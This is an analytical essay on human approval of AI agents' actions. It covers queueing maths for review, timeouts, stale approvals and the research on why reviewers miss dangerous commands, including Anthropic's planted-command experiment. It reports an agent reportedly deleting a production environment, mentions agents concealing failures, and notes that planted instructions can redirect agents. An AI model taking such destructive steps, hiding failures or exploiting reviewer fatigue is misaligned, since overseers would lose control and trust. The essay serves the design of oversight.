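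Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and rejected the claim that AI was the cause. It said the event affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that the same misconfigured role could have caused the problem with any developer tool or with a person typing the commands. It called the claim of a second event "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before any action by default, and that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

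These accounts conflict less than they appear to. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* observed that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If the newspaper's sources are right, the interruption had two causes: the agent chose a destructive step, and the role allowed it. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the interruption, whether a person or an agent was using it. But a role only permits a deletion, so Amazon's explanation leaves open who or what chose to delete the environment.

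The public accounts also don't explain what happened to Kiro's default approval prompt. The engineer may have switched it off, given a standing permission, or seen the request and approved it. The action would have reached a reviewer only in the third case.

Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. This adds a reviewer who hasn't spent the last hour trying to fix the fault. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by an agent. It also matters whether the peer approves each change or only the access. If a colleague approves an hour of production access, that is a session-wide approval, and each command in that hour can still run without separate approval.

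The argument over AI's part in Amazon's outages continued in March, when Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Fortune also reported that the reference had disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

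### When nobody answers

A queue also needs a rule for requests that reviewers don't answer. AWS warns that, without a timeout, an agent can stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. After the timeout, the system can refuse the action, run it or pass it to someone else, depending on the case.

When an agent in auto or bypass mode tries to delete a critical location, Claude Code asks the user for approval and shows a two-minute countdown in the terminal. Pressing any key stops the countdown and gives the user unlimited time to decide. If the countdown ends, Claude Code refuses the command and tells the agent what to do instead, and the rest of the work continues. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message.

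When nobody answers a request to delete production data, refusing it is usually right. Suppose an agent asks to delete a database it thinks is unused, and the administrator doesn't answer within two hours. Refusing saves the data if the agent was wrong, and if it was right, the company only pays for a few more days of storage. But refusing can do damage in other cases. If the action would cancel a stolen password, the thief keeps access while the request waits and after it lapses. And if an agent has shut down the old version of a service and is waiting for permission to start the new one, customers can't use either version.

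A small refund is a better candidate for failing open. A shop's support agent might propose 100 refunds a day, averaging £40, each of which goes through unless a supervisor stops it within four hours. If the supervisor reviews none of them and 2 are mistakes, the shop loses about £80 a day. It may prefer that loss to keeping the other 98 customers waiting. The shop would need to limit the daily total, because a faulty agent might propose 5,000 refunds in one day.

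Passing a request to another reviewer works well when the usual one is away. Suppose an agent asks on Friday evening to replace a website's security certificate, which expires at midnight on Sunday, and the usual reviewer is away until Monday. If the queue fails closed, visitors will see security warnings from Sunday night. If it fails open, the agent changes the live site without review. The queue could instead send the request to the on-call engineer after an hour and to a manager after three. The on-call engineer may know the site less well, but can at least check that the certificate is for the right address. The queue still needs a final default in case the manager doesn't answer either.

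A second reviewer helps much less when the first one is present but overloaded, because the surplus soon creates another backlog. Failing open has a more serious problem under load. Suppose one reviewer can decide 30 requests an hour and catches 75% of the dangerous ones, which make up 2% of all requests. Any request that waits more than an hour runs. Once a backlog has formed, the hourly averages are:

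| Requests | Reviewed | Run unread | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 120 | 30 | 90 | 1.95 |

Between the first row and the last, requests rise sixfold and the number of dangerous actions that run rises almost twentyfold. The reviewer is equally careful in both rows, but in the last row three quarters of the requests time out before review. Failing open therefore removes most of the review when the queue is busiest. The busiest hours may also be the riskiest, because during an outage many agents can propose repairs at once while their reviewers are dealing with the same outage.

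A queue that failed closed at 120 requests an hour would let through only 0.15 dangerous actions, but it would also refuse about 88 harmless ones. A company losing that much work has an incentive to lengthen the timeout, add allow rules or let the queue fail open. If the queue fails open, its log should record releases by timeout separately from approvals. Otherwise the 90 unread actions in the last row would look as if someone had approved them.

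## What happens when requests outnumber reviewers

Waits in an approval queue become long well before the reviewers reach their limit. Past the limit, the backlog grows for as long as the load lasts. Telephone engineers worked out the mathematics in the early twentieth century, when they needed to know how many lines and operators an exchange required. It uses four quantities:

- The arrival rate, λ, is the number of requests that reach the queue each hour.
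- The service rate, μ, is the number of requests one reviewer can decide in an hour.
- The number of reviewers is c.
- Utilization, ρ, is the share of the reviewers' time that the requests take up, or λ/(cμ).

### The arithmetic of a shared queue

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, applies the standard Erlang C formula to human review. The average time a request waits before a reviewer opens it is

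W = P / (cμ − λ)

where P is the probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy. If a = λ/μ and A = a^c / (c! × (1 − ρ)), then

P = A / (A + 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!)

Besanson gives λ as a rate per agent, but the formula is correct only if λ is the combined rate of requests from all the agents that share the reviewers. By Little's law, the average number of requests waiting is then λ × W.

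Suppose 50 agents each make 20 tool calls an hour and the mediator escalates 10% of them. That sends 100 requests an hour to three reviewers. If each request takes a reviewer 90 seconds, the three can together decide 120 an hour.

| Requests an hour | Utilization | Average wait | Requests waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | about 2 minutes | 3 or 4 |
| 115 | 96% | about 11 minutes | 21 |
| 200 | 167% | keeps growing | 80 more each hour |

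At 100 requests an hour, each reviewer is free for about ten minutes of the hour, but 70% of requests still wait because they happen to arrive close together. A 15% rise in requests makes the average wait five times as long, because the reviewers then have almost no free time to catch up.

The last row shows what happens if the company doubles its agents to 100 but keeps three reviewers. After an eight-hour day, 640 requests are waiting, which is more than five hours' work for the whole team. The reviewers could keep pace by cutting each review to 54 seconds, but they would have no free time, and waits would still lengthen whenever requests bunched together. They would have to cut reviews to 45 seconds to return to 83% utilization. Six reviewers taking 90 seconds each would do better, with an average wait of under a minute.

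If the company doesn't hire more reviewers, requests wait longer, approvals are out of date by the time they arrive, reviewers read faster, or the company loosens its approval requirements. Usually more than one of these happens.

### Delay

The backlog in the table's last row grows because the agents carry on with other tasks while they wait. If all 100 stop until they get an answer, the backlog levels off, but they lose working time. Each agent works for about 30 minutes between requests, and the reviewers process 120 requests an hour. By Little's law, each cycle of working and waiting then takes 50 minutes. Agents spend 20 of those minutes waiting, so the company gets the work of 60 agents from the 100 it runs.

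Besanson judges a delay against the action's reversibility window, the time within which someone can undo the action without a growing cost. If the average wait is longer than this window, the escalation is too slow to count as oversight. In Besanson's example, an agent needs a manager's approval to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more, and the system denies the order if approval doesn't come within 600 seconds.

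Comparing the window with the average wait is a lenient test, because many requests wait much longer than the average. With the three reviewers above and 100 requests an hour, the average wait is 2 minutes, but about 2.5% of requests would still be waiting after 10 minutes. At 115 requests an hour, that share rises to about 40%.

### Stale approvals

An approval that was right when the reviewer gave it can be wrong by the time the action runs. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer whose AI agent can settle claims under $5,000 by itself, while larger ones go to a senior reviewer. The agent approves $4,800 for one claim, but before the insurer pays, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200.

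Sometimes the action stays the same but the facts change after approval. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a company approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the vendor. A digest of the payment would still match, so this case requires rechecking the facts, as UT Austin's slides describe.

Bhadane and colleagues' controller stores every fact and rule behind an approval and withdraws permission if any of them changes. They replayed 42 scripted cases in which 15 approvals later became invalid. The controller stopped 14 of those actions before they took effect and triggered a remedy for the other, which had already gone through. The comparison system was designed never to recheck an approval, so the replay illustrates the value of rechecking but doesn't show that this method is better than others.

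Agents that share a budget can also make each other's approvals stale. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits while one agent's request to spend another is waiting for review. Before the reviewer approves it, a second agent spends the last credit. If the approval then takes effect, the team will have spent 11.

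Rechecking the budget after the approval prevents the overspend, but a failed recheck wastes the reviewer's work, and the agent may have to ask again. The alternative is to reserve the money while the request waits. Peng and Wu tested both with one transfer awaiting approval, one rival for the same budget and 16 unrelated transfers. With rechecking, the rival spent the money first, and the approved transfer could not go ahead. Reserving the money prevented this. The 16 unrelated transfers went ahead during the wait in both cases. However, the approval delay in these tests was only about a second. A five-hour wait would make the reserved money unavailable for five hours, and waits get longer as the backlog grows.

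Approvals go stale at very different rates in different systems. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured this in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Of the approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% were wrong eight simulator steps later. In an online marketplace, about twice as many verdicts had changed after eight steps as after one. In the sensor network, nearly half had changed after one step, and longer delays made little difference. Shortening the queue would therefore help in the marketplace but hardly at all in the sensor network, where the mediator would have to recheck each approval when it is used.

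### Faster reading

Reviewers can also keep up by spending less time on each request. This can be a reasonable choice. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewer of AI-written drafts who is neither tired nor careless and wants only to minimise the total cost of errors and delays. Such a reviewer checks a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above

θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of the delay that a unit of review time imposes on everything else in the queue, κ is how quickly review removes errors, and K is the cost of an error that gets through. As the queue fills, θ rises, so the reviewer lets more drafts through unread and spends less time on the rest.

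In one calculation, risky drafts become more common, which adds to the reviewer's work and raises the threshold for checking a draft from about an 11% chance of error to about 33%. The reviewer would check a draft with a 20% chance of error in the first case but not in the second. Telling reviewers in an approval queue to be careful may therefore achieve little if their workload leaves them too little time to read carefully.

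*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a finding that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents when promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. The patents they granted were also less likely to be valid. Patent examination takes far longer than a 90-second approval, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agent requests.

### A weaker gate

The company can instead escalate fewer actions. Its 100 agents make 2,000 calls an hour, so cutting the escalated share from 10% to 5% would bring the queue back to 100 requests an hour. The other 100 actions an hour that used to go to a reviewer would then run without review.

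*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) shows when the cheapest policy is to escalate only the riskier tasks as the queue grows. In the model, a controller gives each task a risk score and escalates it if the expected cost of an automated error exceeds the cost of a review plus the cost of delaying other requests. The delay cost rises with the backlog, so a task must be riskier to be escalated when the queue is long. Wang and Rachev call this congestion shedding. It works as intended only if the risk scores are accurate and the company has put a realistic price on errors.

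In the same model, shedding has a limit. Suppose the company requires a person to review every action above a certain risk, and these actions make up 7% of all calls. With 100 agents, that is 140 requests an hour, but the three reviewers can decide only 120. Wang and Rachev prove that either the backlog then grows without limit or the company breaks its own safety rule. No choice of threshold avoids both problems, so the company needs more reviewers or fewer actions.

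An advantage of loosening the approval rules, rather than reviewing requests faster, is that others can see and question the change. When reviewers speed up, the approvals in the log look the same as before.

### Bursts, retries and common causes

The Erlang C formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution, and that a request never comes back after a reviewer has decided on it, but agents violate all three assumptions.

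Agents often request approval in bursts. One refactoring job that produces 40 requests at once will occupy a team of three reviewers for 20 minutes, even if nothing else arrives. The hourly average doesn't show these bursts. They do less harm if the requests are similar enough for a reviewer to decide them together.

Review times may also vary more than the formula assumes. If nine requests in ten take 30 seconds to review and the tenth takes ten and a half minutes, the average is still 90 seconds. But in Bartolucci and Vivo's formula for a single reviewer, the wait depends on the average of the squared review times, so a few long reviews increase it sharply. Here the wait is 2.5 times as long as under the usual assumption, and the effect on a team of three is similar.

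Retries add requests to the queue. An agent may respond to a refusal with a slightly different command, or a stale approval may need a second decision. If one in ten of the original 100 requests comes back once, the reviewers receive 110 an hour and the average wait rises from 2 minutes to 5. Besanson therefore recommends telling agents the rules in advance, so that they propose fewer actions that the rules will stop. Besanson argues that halving arrivals this way can help a saturated queue more than hiring reviewers. The mediator still has to enforce the rules, because an agent can misjudge whether one applies.

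Requests with a common cause are harder to plan for. When a shared password expires or a server fails, all 50 agents may ask for help within the same minute. Their proposals are also most likely to be wrong at these times. In Wang and Rachev's model, whatever makes the automated system less reliable also increases the number of cases that need a person. A reviewer can settle all 50 requests with one decision if they recognise the cause, but they may make the same mistake on every request if they misunderstand it.

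The waits in the table are therefore closer to a minimum than a forecast, at least for agents that keep working while they wait. The formula also assumes that reviewers work at a constant speed, but people tend to speed up when a queue builds and slow down after a long period of overwork.

### Turan's tiring reviewer

Extra requests take time to review. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that they can also cause a reviewer to miss dangerous actions that the same reviewer would have caught in a shorter queue. If so, sending more actions for review can make a system less safe.

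Turan simulates a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests decided so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests catches every dangerous action among the first 25. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

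For the simulation, Turan chose 125 difficult actions by coding agents and labelled them by hand. Of these, 83 count as dangerous and 42 as safe. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gives each action a risk score. Actions that score above a threshold go to the reviewer, and the rest run. Turan tried different thresholds to find the one that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
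|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, then, 42% of dangerous actions get through when the guard escalates 64% of all actions, and 57% get through when it escalates all of them. Nobody reviewed anything in this experiment. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to people's behaviour, and says so plainly. The percentages are no guide to how real reviewers perform, but the argument behind them is worth examining:

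1. A reviewer becomes less reliable as decided requests accumulate.
2. A harmless request tires the reviewer as much as a dangerous one.
3. The guard can tell, at least roughly, which actions are harmless.
4. The amount of reviewing capacity is fixed.
5. So letting the safest-looking actions run keeps the reviewer fresher for the others and, up to a point, prevents more misses than it causes.

Unlike Turan's reviewer, real reviewers do not start out perfect. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of the planted commands. If reviewers are that unreliable from the start and get no worse, extra requests waste their time but don't cause extra misses. The argument therefore holds only if reviewers get worse during a session. The next section examines the evidence for such a decline.

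The second premise could be wrong in either direction. Reviewing a request to list a folder may take two seconds and no effort. But after a long run of trivial requests, a reviewer may learn to click "approve" without reading.

Turan describes the result as a direct consequence of the fatigue curve, but withholding requests helps only if the guard also ranks actions well. If the guard's scores were random, it would withhold dangerous and harmless actions at the same rate. Even Turan's exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so under the formula every additional review would raise the expected number of catches, and escalating everything would be best. Turan's guard ranked actions well enough for the reviewer to benefit, even though on this difficult set it could escalate every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too.

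The fixed capacity matters just as much. Five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could decide all 125 requests without tiring, and in the simulation they would catch every dangerous action. The formula also leaves out time, so a simulated reviewer tires as much from deciding 125 requests over a week as from deciding them in an hour. If a night's sleep restores attention, spreading the requests over several days would help without letting any action run unreviewed.

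The best share of 64% wouldn't carry over to an ordinary queue either, because two thirds of the actions in Turan's paper are dangerous, whereas most requests agents make at work are harmless. Someone who wants a harmful action approved can also raise the volume deliberately, so a queue needs a plan for loads well above normal.

### Refusing the surplus and capping review time

In Turan's simulation, actions that aren't sent to the reviewer run without approval. The mediator could refuse them instead. If the reviewer stopped after 25 requests and the mediator refused the other 100 actions, no dangerous action would get through. Assuming the actions came in random order, the mediator would also refuse about 34 of the 42 safe ones. In an ordinary queue, where nearly all actions are harmless, it would refuse many more safe actions.

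Besanson accepts that drawback, and SARC fails closed whenever no reviewer can answer within the reversibility window. To keep such refusals rare, under Besanson's staffing rule, whoever decides what to escalate must set the number of reviewers at the same time. If the wait is still too long, the company can add reviewers or block that class of action. Besanson also suggests escalating earlier, which gives the reviewer more time before a deadline but lengthens the queue if it means escalating more actions.

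Naito proposes protecting the time for each review. The load on reviewers is the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. In the example with 100 agents, 200 requests of 90 seconds each take five hours to read, but three reviewers can do only three hours of reading per hour. Naito would cap total review time, for instance at 100 hours a week for an office, and count an item as finished only after a reviewer has examined it to the required depth. Unfinished items would carry over to the next period. The office would set the cap using its own records of how error rates rise with workload.

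Naito proves that the cap limits the reviewers' hours no matter how many requests arrive. The backlog still grows without bound if the work admitted keeps exceeding the cap, so an institution also has to control what enters the queue. If the load grows at a steady percentage, hiring alone only postpones the overload. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones it by 2.6 years.

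Naito designed the scheme for patent offices, courts and journals, which can't choose how many people send them work. A company that runs its own agents can choose how many to run. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulates mixed software teams in which every supervised agent uses some of the developers' time, so the available hours limit how many such agents a team can have. By the same reasoning, the company with three reviewers should run about 50 agents, unless it can get each one to make fewer requests.

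If the company runs 100 agents anyway, but caps review time and refuses unreviewed requests by default, reviewers could spend a full 90 seconds on each of 120 requests an hour, and the other 80 would be refused. If agents resubmitted their refused requests, more than 200 would arrive each hour and a larger share would be refused. These refusals would block much of the agents' work, but the company could count them and decide whether to pay for more reviewers. If the reviewers instead spent only 54 seconds on each request, the log would show 200 decisions an hour and no sign of a shortage of reviewers.

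## Why reviewers stop catching dangerous actions

Turan's case for withholding safe-looking requests depends on approval fatigue, in which reviewers scrutinize requests less carefully as they accumulate. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation.

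People also use the phrase for failures that have little to do with tiredness. A reviewer may approve a dangerous command because the last 200 prompts looked the same, because dangerous commands are rare, or because the agent is usually right. The reviewer may also have been interrupted during other work, be close to a deadline, or no longer know the system well enough to see the danger. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly separates over-trust, decision fatigue, disengagement and loss of skill. Rest or a shorter queue would help with only some of these causes.

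### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic published an experiment on human reviewers in August 2026. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who were told it was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

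Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The steep fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% fits the definition of approval fatigue, but it accounts for few of the misses. If every tester had caught the command as often as those who saw it early, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 of the 910 misses would still have happened. Turan is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but removing harmless requests from the queue could at best keep the catch rate of reviewers like these near 17%.

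The 5% figure is also less certain than the overall result. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command late. If no group did better than 17%, the late group can't have included more than about 300 people, so the figure is based on 15 refusals at most. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the early and late figures come from different people. The comparison is fair if the experimenters chose at random when each tester would see the command. But if testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the late group may have contained more careless people from the start.

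Because the experiment used only one command per tester, its results also don't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt and would catch nearly everything, or whether every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of catching the command. Choosing reviewers well would help a company in the first case but not in the second.

The setting could have biased the result in either direction. A tester loses nothing if a command wipes a practice environment, and may want to finish the job and get paid. Programmers might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and these commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many harmful requests look routine.

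Anthropic also used the result to justify making auto mode the default. Its announcement doesn't list the commands or the testers' instructions, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what programmers catch in their own projects. It is still strong evidence that an approval prompt can fail most of the time, even when the command is dangerous and the reviewer is a professional.

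### Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that keeps recurring, and it happens without a decision to stop paying attention. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports that brain scans showed a dramatic drop in activity in the visual processing centres after only the second exposure to a warning. This may help explain why even the early testers did badly in Anthropic's experiment. They had probably seen several prompts already, and some may have picked up the habit of clicking in their own work.

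A field experiment measured the effect on behaviour. Researchers set up an Android app store and had 102 US students download and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four specific permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card. The students passed a quiz on these four permissions, and their instructions warned that reviewing too many dangerous apps could cost them course credit.

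Students who saw the same warning design throughout went from rejecting 87% of dangerous apps to rejecting 55%. The rate fell less, to 76%, when the design kept changing. The students knew the right answer and had a reason to give it, so ignorance can't explain the decline.

The students saw about five warnings a day, or roughly 70 in all. Their catch rate therefore fell by less than half a percentage point per warning, compared with the two points Turan assumed for a reviewer past capacity. They also had nights and weekends off. After a break of a day or more, the odds that a student would reject a dangerous app roughly doubled, although that estimate is imprecise. Spreading requests over several days can only help if rest restores attention, and it seems to restore some, but it didn't stop the decline over the three weeks.

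People ignore some kinds of warning more than others. In data on about 25 million browser warnings from 2013, Firefox users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings and Chrome users 23.2%. For warnings about a website's security certificate, which can result from a harmless configuration mistake, the rates were 33.0% and 70.2%. Chrome also showed nearly three times as many certificate warnings as malware warnings. People probably learn which kinds of warning are usually false alarms. By this reasoning, an agent's permission prompts are especially easy to ignore, because almost all the requests are harmless and the same box appears for a test run and for a deletion.

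### When danger is rare

Rarity also causes reviewers to miss things, even when they haven't grown used to a particular prompt. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, with airport screening and mammograms in mind. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

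People can miss targets even more often when the targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport security officers also miss rare targets, so professional training doesn't remove the problem.

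*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers could distinguish them from other items about as well as when they were common, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. Professionals showed the same shift as novices. The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they were right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

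Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute more of the misses to lapses in attention. They had 60 people search for a T among Ls 1,420 times each, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, knowing how rare the targets were barely improved their predictions of misses. They conclude that mind wandering explains much of why people miss rare targets more often, but probably not all of it.

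Reviewers miss some dangerous actions because they respond too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they often notice and correct a miss if they get the chance. In later experiments with realistic luggage images, people still missed targets more often when they were rare, even with a chance to correct their responses. In an approval queue, reviewers have that chance only if the mediator briefly holds the action after they click "approve".

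These results may not apply to approvals, because a reviewer judges one request at a time instead of searching a crowded image. Caruso and colleagues point out that in some tasks where people judge items one at a time without feedback, the opposite happens, and people start to include borderline cases in a category as it becomes rarer. A reviewer who rarely saw dangerous commands might then grow suspicious of harmless ones.

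Reviewers do get some feedback, however. After nearly every approval, the work continues and nothing visibly breaks, even when the approval was a mistake whose effects appear later. This feedback should make them more reluctant to refuse, as in the search experiments.

### Trust in the agent

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount signs that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

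Approving an agent's action is tempting because it takes one click, while refusing usually means explaining the objection and waiting for another proposal. The agent's record adds to the temptation, since a programmer who has approved 300 sensible commands has good reason to expect the next one to be sensible too.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. About 32% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. This is a sensible way to divide attention, but it works badly for rare failures. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous request once in 2,000 actions. Most programmers who review 300 actions will see no dangerous requests, so they learn little about whether the next one is safe. An attacker can also plant an instruction that makes a reliable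 agent propose something it has never proposed before.

### Interruptions and deadlines

A permission prompt usually arrives while the user is doing something else. In experiments with security messages that interrupted another task, people disregarded about 80% of them on average, and 87% when they were transferring information. People did much better when the message was delayed until a moment of low mental load. Divided attention causes this problem, so it can affect the first prompt of the day as much as the fiftieth.

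Agents interrupt users often. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. A user with several sessions open also has to remember what each agent is trying to do. A dedicated reviewer on a shared queue has fewer competing tasks.

Deadlines can lead reviewers to skip the review altogether. Another interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything". The plan was to test the result and ship it if it worked. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

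The laboratory evidence on time pressure is weaker. Caruso and colleagues found that time limits, even those under six seconds, made no reliable difference to how much evidence searchers wanted before they reported a target. They caution that the timed tasks may have been easier. Laboratory participants still have to look at the image, whereas a programmer with a deadline can approve a request without reading it. A closer comparison is the patent examiners described earlier, who searched less when they had fewer hours for each application.

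The person approving an agent's actions also wants the task finished. A tired reviewer with no stake in the outcome might refuse when in doubt, but a programmer with a deadline loses time with each refusal, and so has an incentive to approve even when well rested.

### The 97% approval rate

Anthropic argues that users' 97% approval rate suggests that many of them click by reflex. It may be right about the users, but the rate alone is weak evidence, as the earlier comparison of two reviewers showed. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 3 are dangerous, and a reviewer refuses 30. Those 30 may include all three dangerous requests or none. Someone who refused 30 requests at random would have only a 9% chance of catching at least one of the three. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.7% of the requests, which is more than the 97% approved in this example. Most of the 30 refusals must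 therefore have reasons other than danger, such as a user changing their mind or preferring a different command.

Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93% for Claude Code. A rise from 93% to 97% means the share of refusals more than halved. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made better proposals, or the product may have stopped asking about some of the actions users had been refusing.

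The contrast with plans is more informative. Users reject plans 13 times as often as single actions (39% against 3%), so they evidently haven't stopped reading everything the agent sends them. But a plan differs from a permission prompt in several ways at once:

- It is written in ordinary language and describes the user's own goal.
- It comes before the work starts, when the user is waiting for it.
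- It is much rarer than a permission prompt.
- Rejecting it is a normal way to steer the agent, and costs little.

Plans probably also deserve rejection more often, since an agent is more likely to misjudge a whole task than to propose a bad folder listing. The 39% figure therefore shows that people will push back on an agent under some conditions, but not which of them would make people catch more dangerous commands.

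### How practitioners describe their own decisions

Salerno and colleagues asked people what they do when a request appears. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and they could choose more than one answer:

| Habit | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
| Check which file the request names | 32% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25% |
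| Approve by default | 21% |

Respondents said they adjusted their scrutiny to the risk. About 77% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Just over 30% were more careful at work than on personal projects. These habits can save attention without losing much safety if the user can recognise a risky request at a glance, which is hard when the command shows only a script's name.

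A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Another, however, became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the one-third figure for people who admitted to becoming less careful is probably an underestimate. The sample came from professional contacts, Reddit and social networks, so it may overrepresent people with strong views about agents.

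In the survey, 56% said they would never give an agent root access (full administrative control of the machine), and 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. Yet in Anthropic's experiment, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command. Part of the gap must come from the different people and settings. But someone reading an approval prompt also has to find the danger in a line of code, whereas a question about root access states it plainly.

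Some systems learn a user's preferences from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues conclude that if someone approved 40 similar requests because they were tired or in a hurry, such a system would learn to allow something the user never chose to allow. It would then stop requesting approval, so the user would have no later chance to notice the mistake.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

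Most of the failures so far take minutes, hours or weeks to develop. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that longer use does deeper damage, because it erodes the very abilities that reviewers need. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper combines evidence of very different kinds:

| Step in the argument | Evidence about agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
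|---|---|---|
| Agents produce more than their users can follow | Interviews with developers, and companies' reports of approval fatigue | Research on attention and awareness |
| Overloaded users fall back on shortcuts | Interviews with developers | Experiments with AI advice |
| Long use weakens skill and vigilance | None that follows reviewers over months | Older automation, medicine and chatbots |
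| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Cases of agents concealing failures | Chatbot users' preference for flattering models |

The evidence about agents is strongest for the first two steps. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed developers who oversee coding agents and found that they treated an agent's plan as a faithful description of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and often work, but a plan to "tidy the repository" may not mention the branches the agent will delete. Interviews can show that people use these shortcuts, but not how many dangerous actions get through as a result. Passi is an author of both papers, so the interviews aren't independent support.

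The claim about skill draws on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues also cite recent evidence from other fields, including early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot and an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies. None of this work studied people who approve an agent's actions.

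The nearest evidence about coding agents comes from Balepur and colleagues (2026), whom Salerno and colleagues cite. Students who used the agents completed more of their initial tasks but understood the code less well. A reviewer with a poor understanding of the code may not see why a command is dangerous. But poor understanding doesn't imply a loss of skill. An experienced programmer may understand an agent's code poorly simply because they didn't write it.

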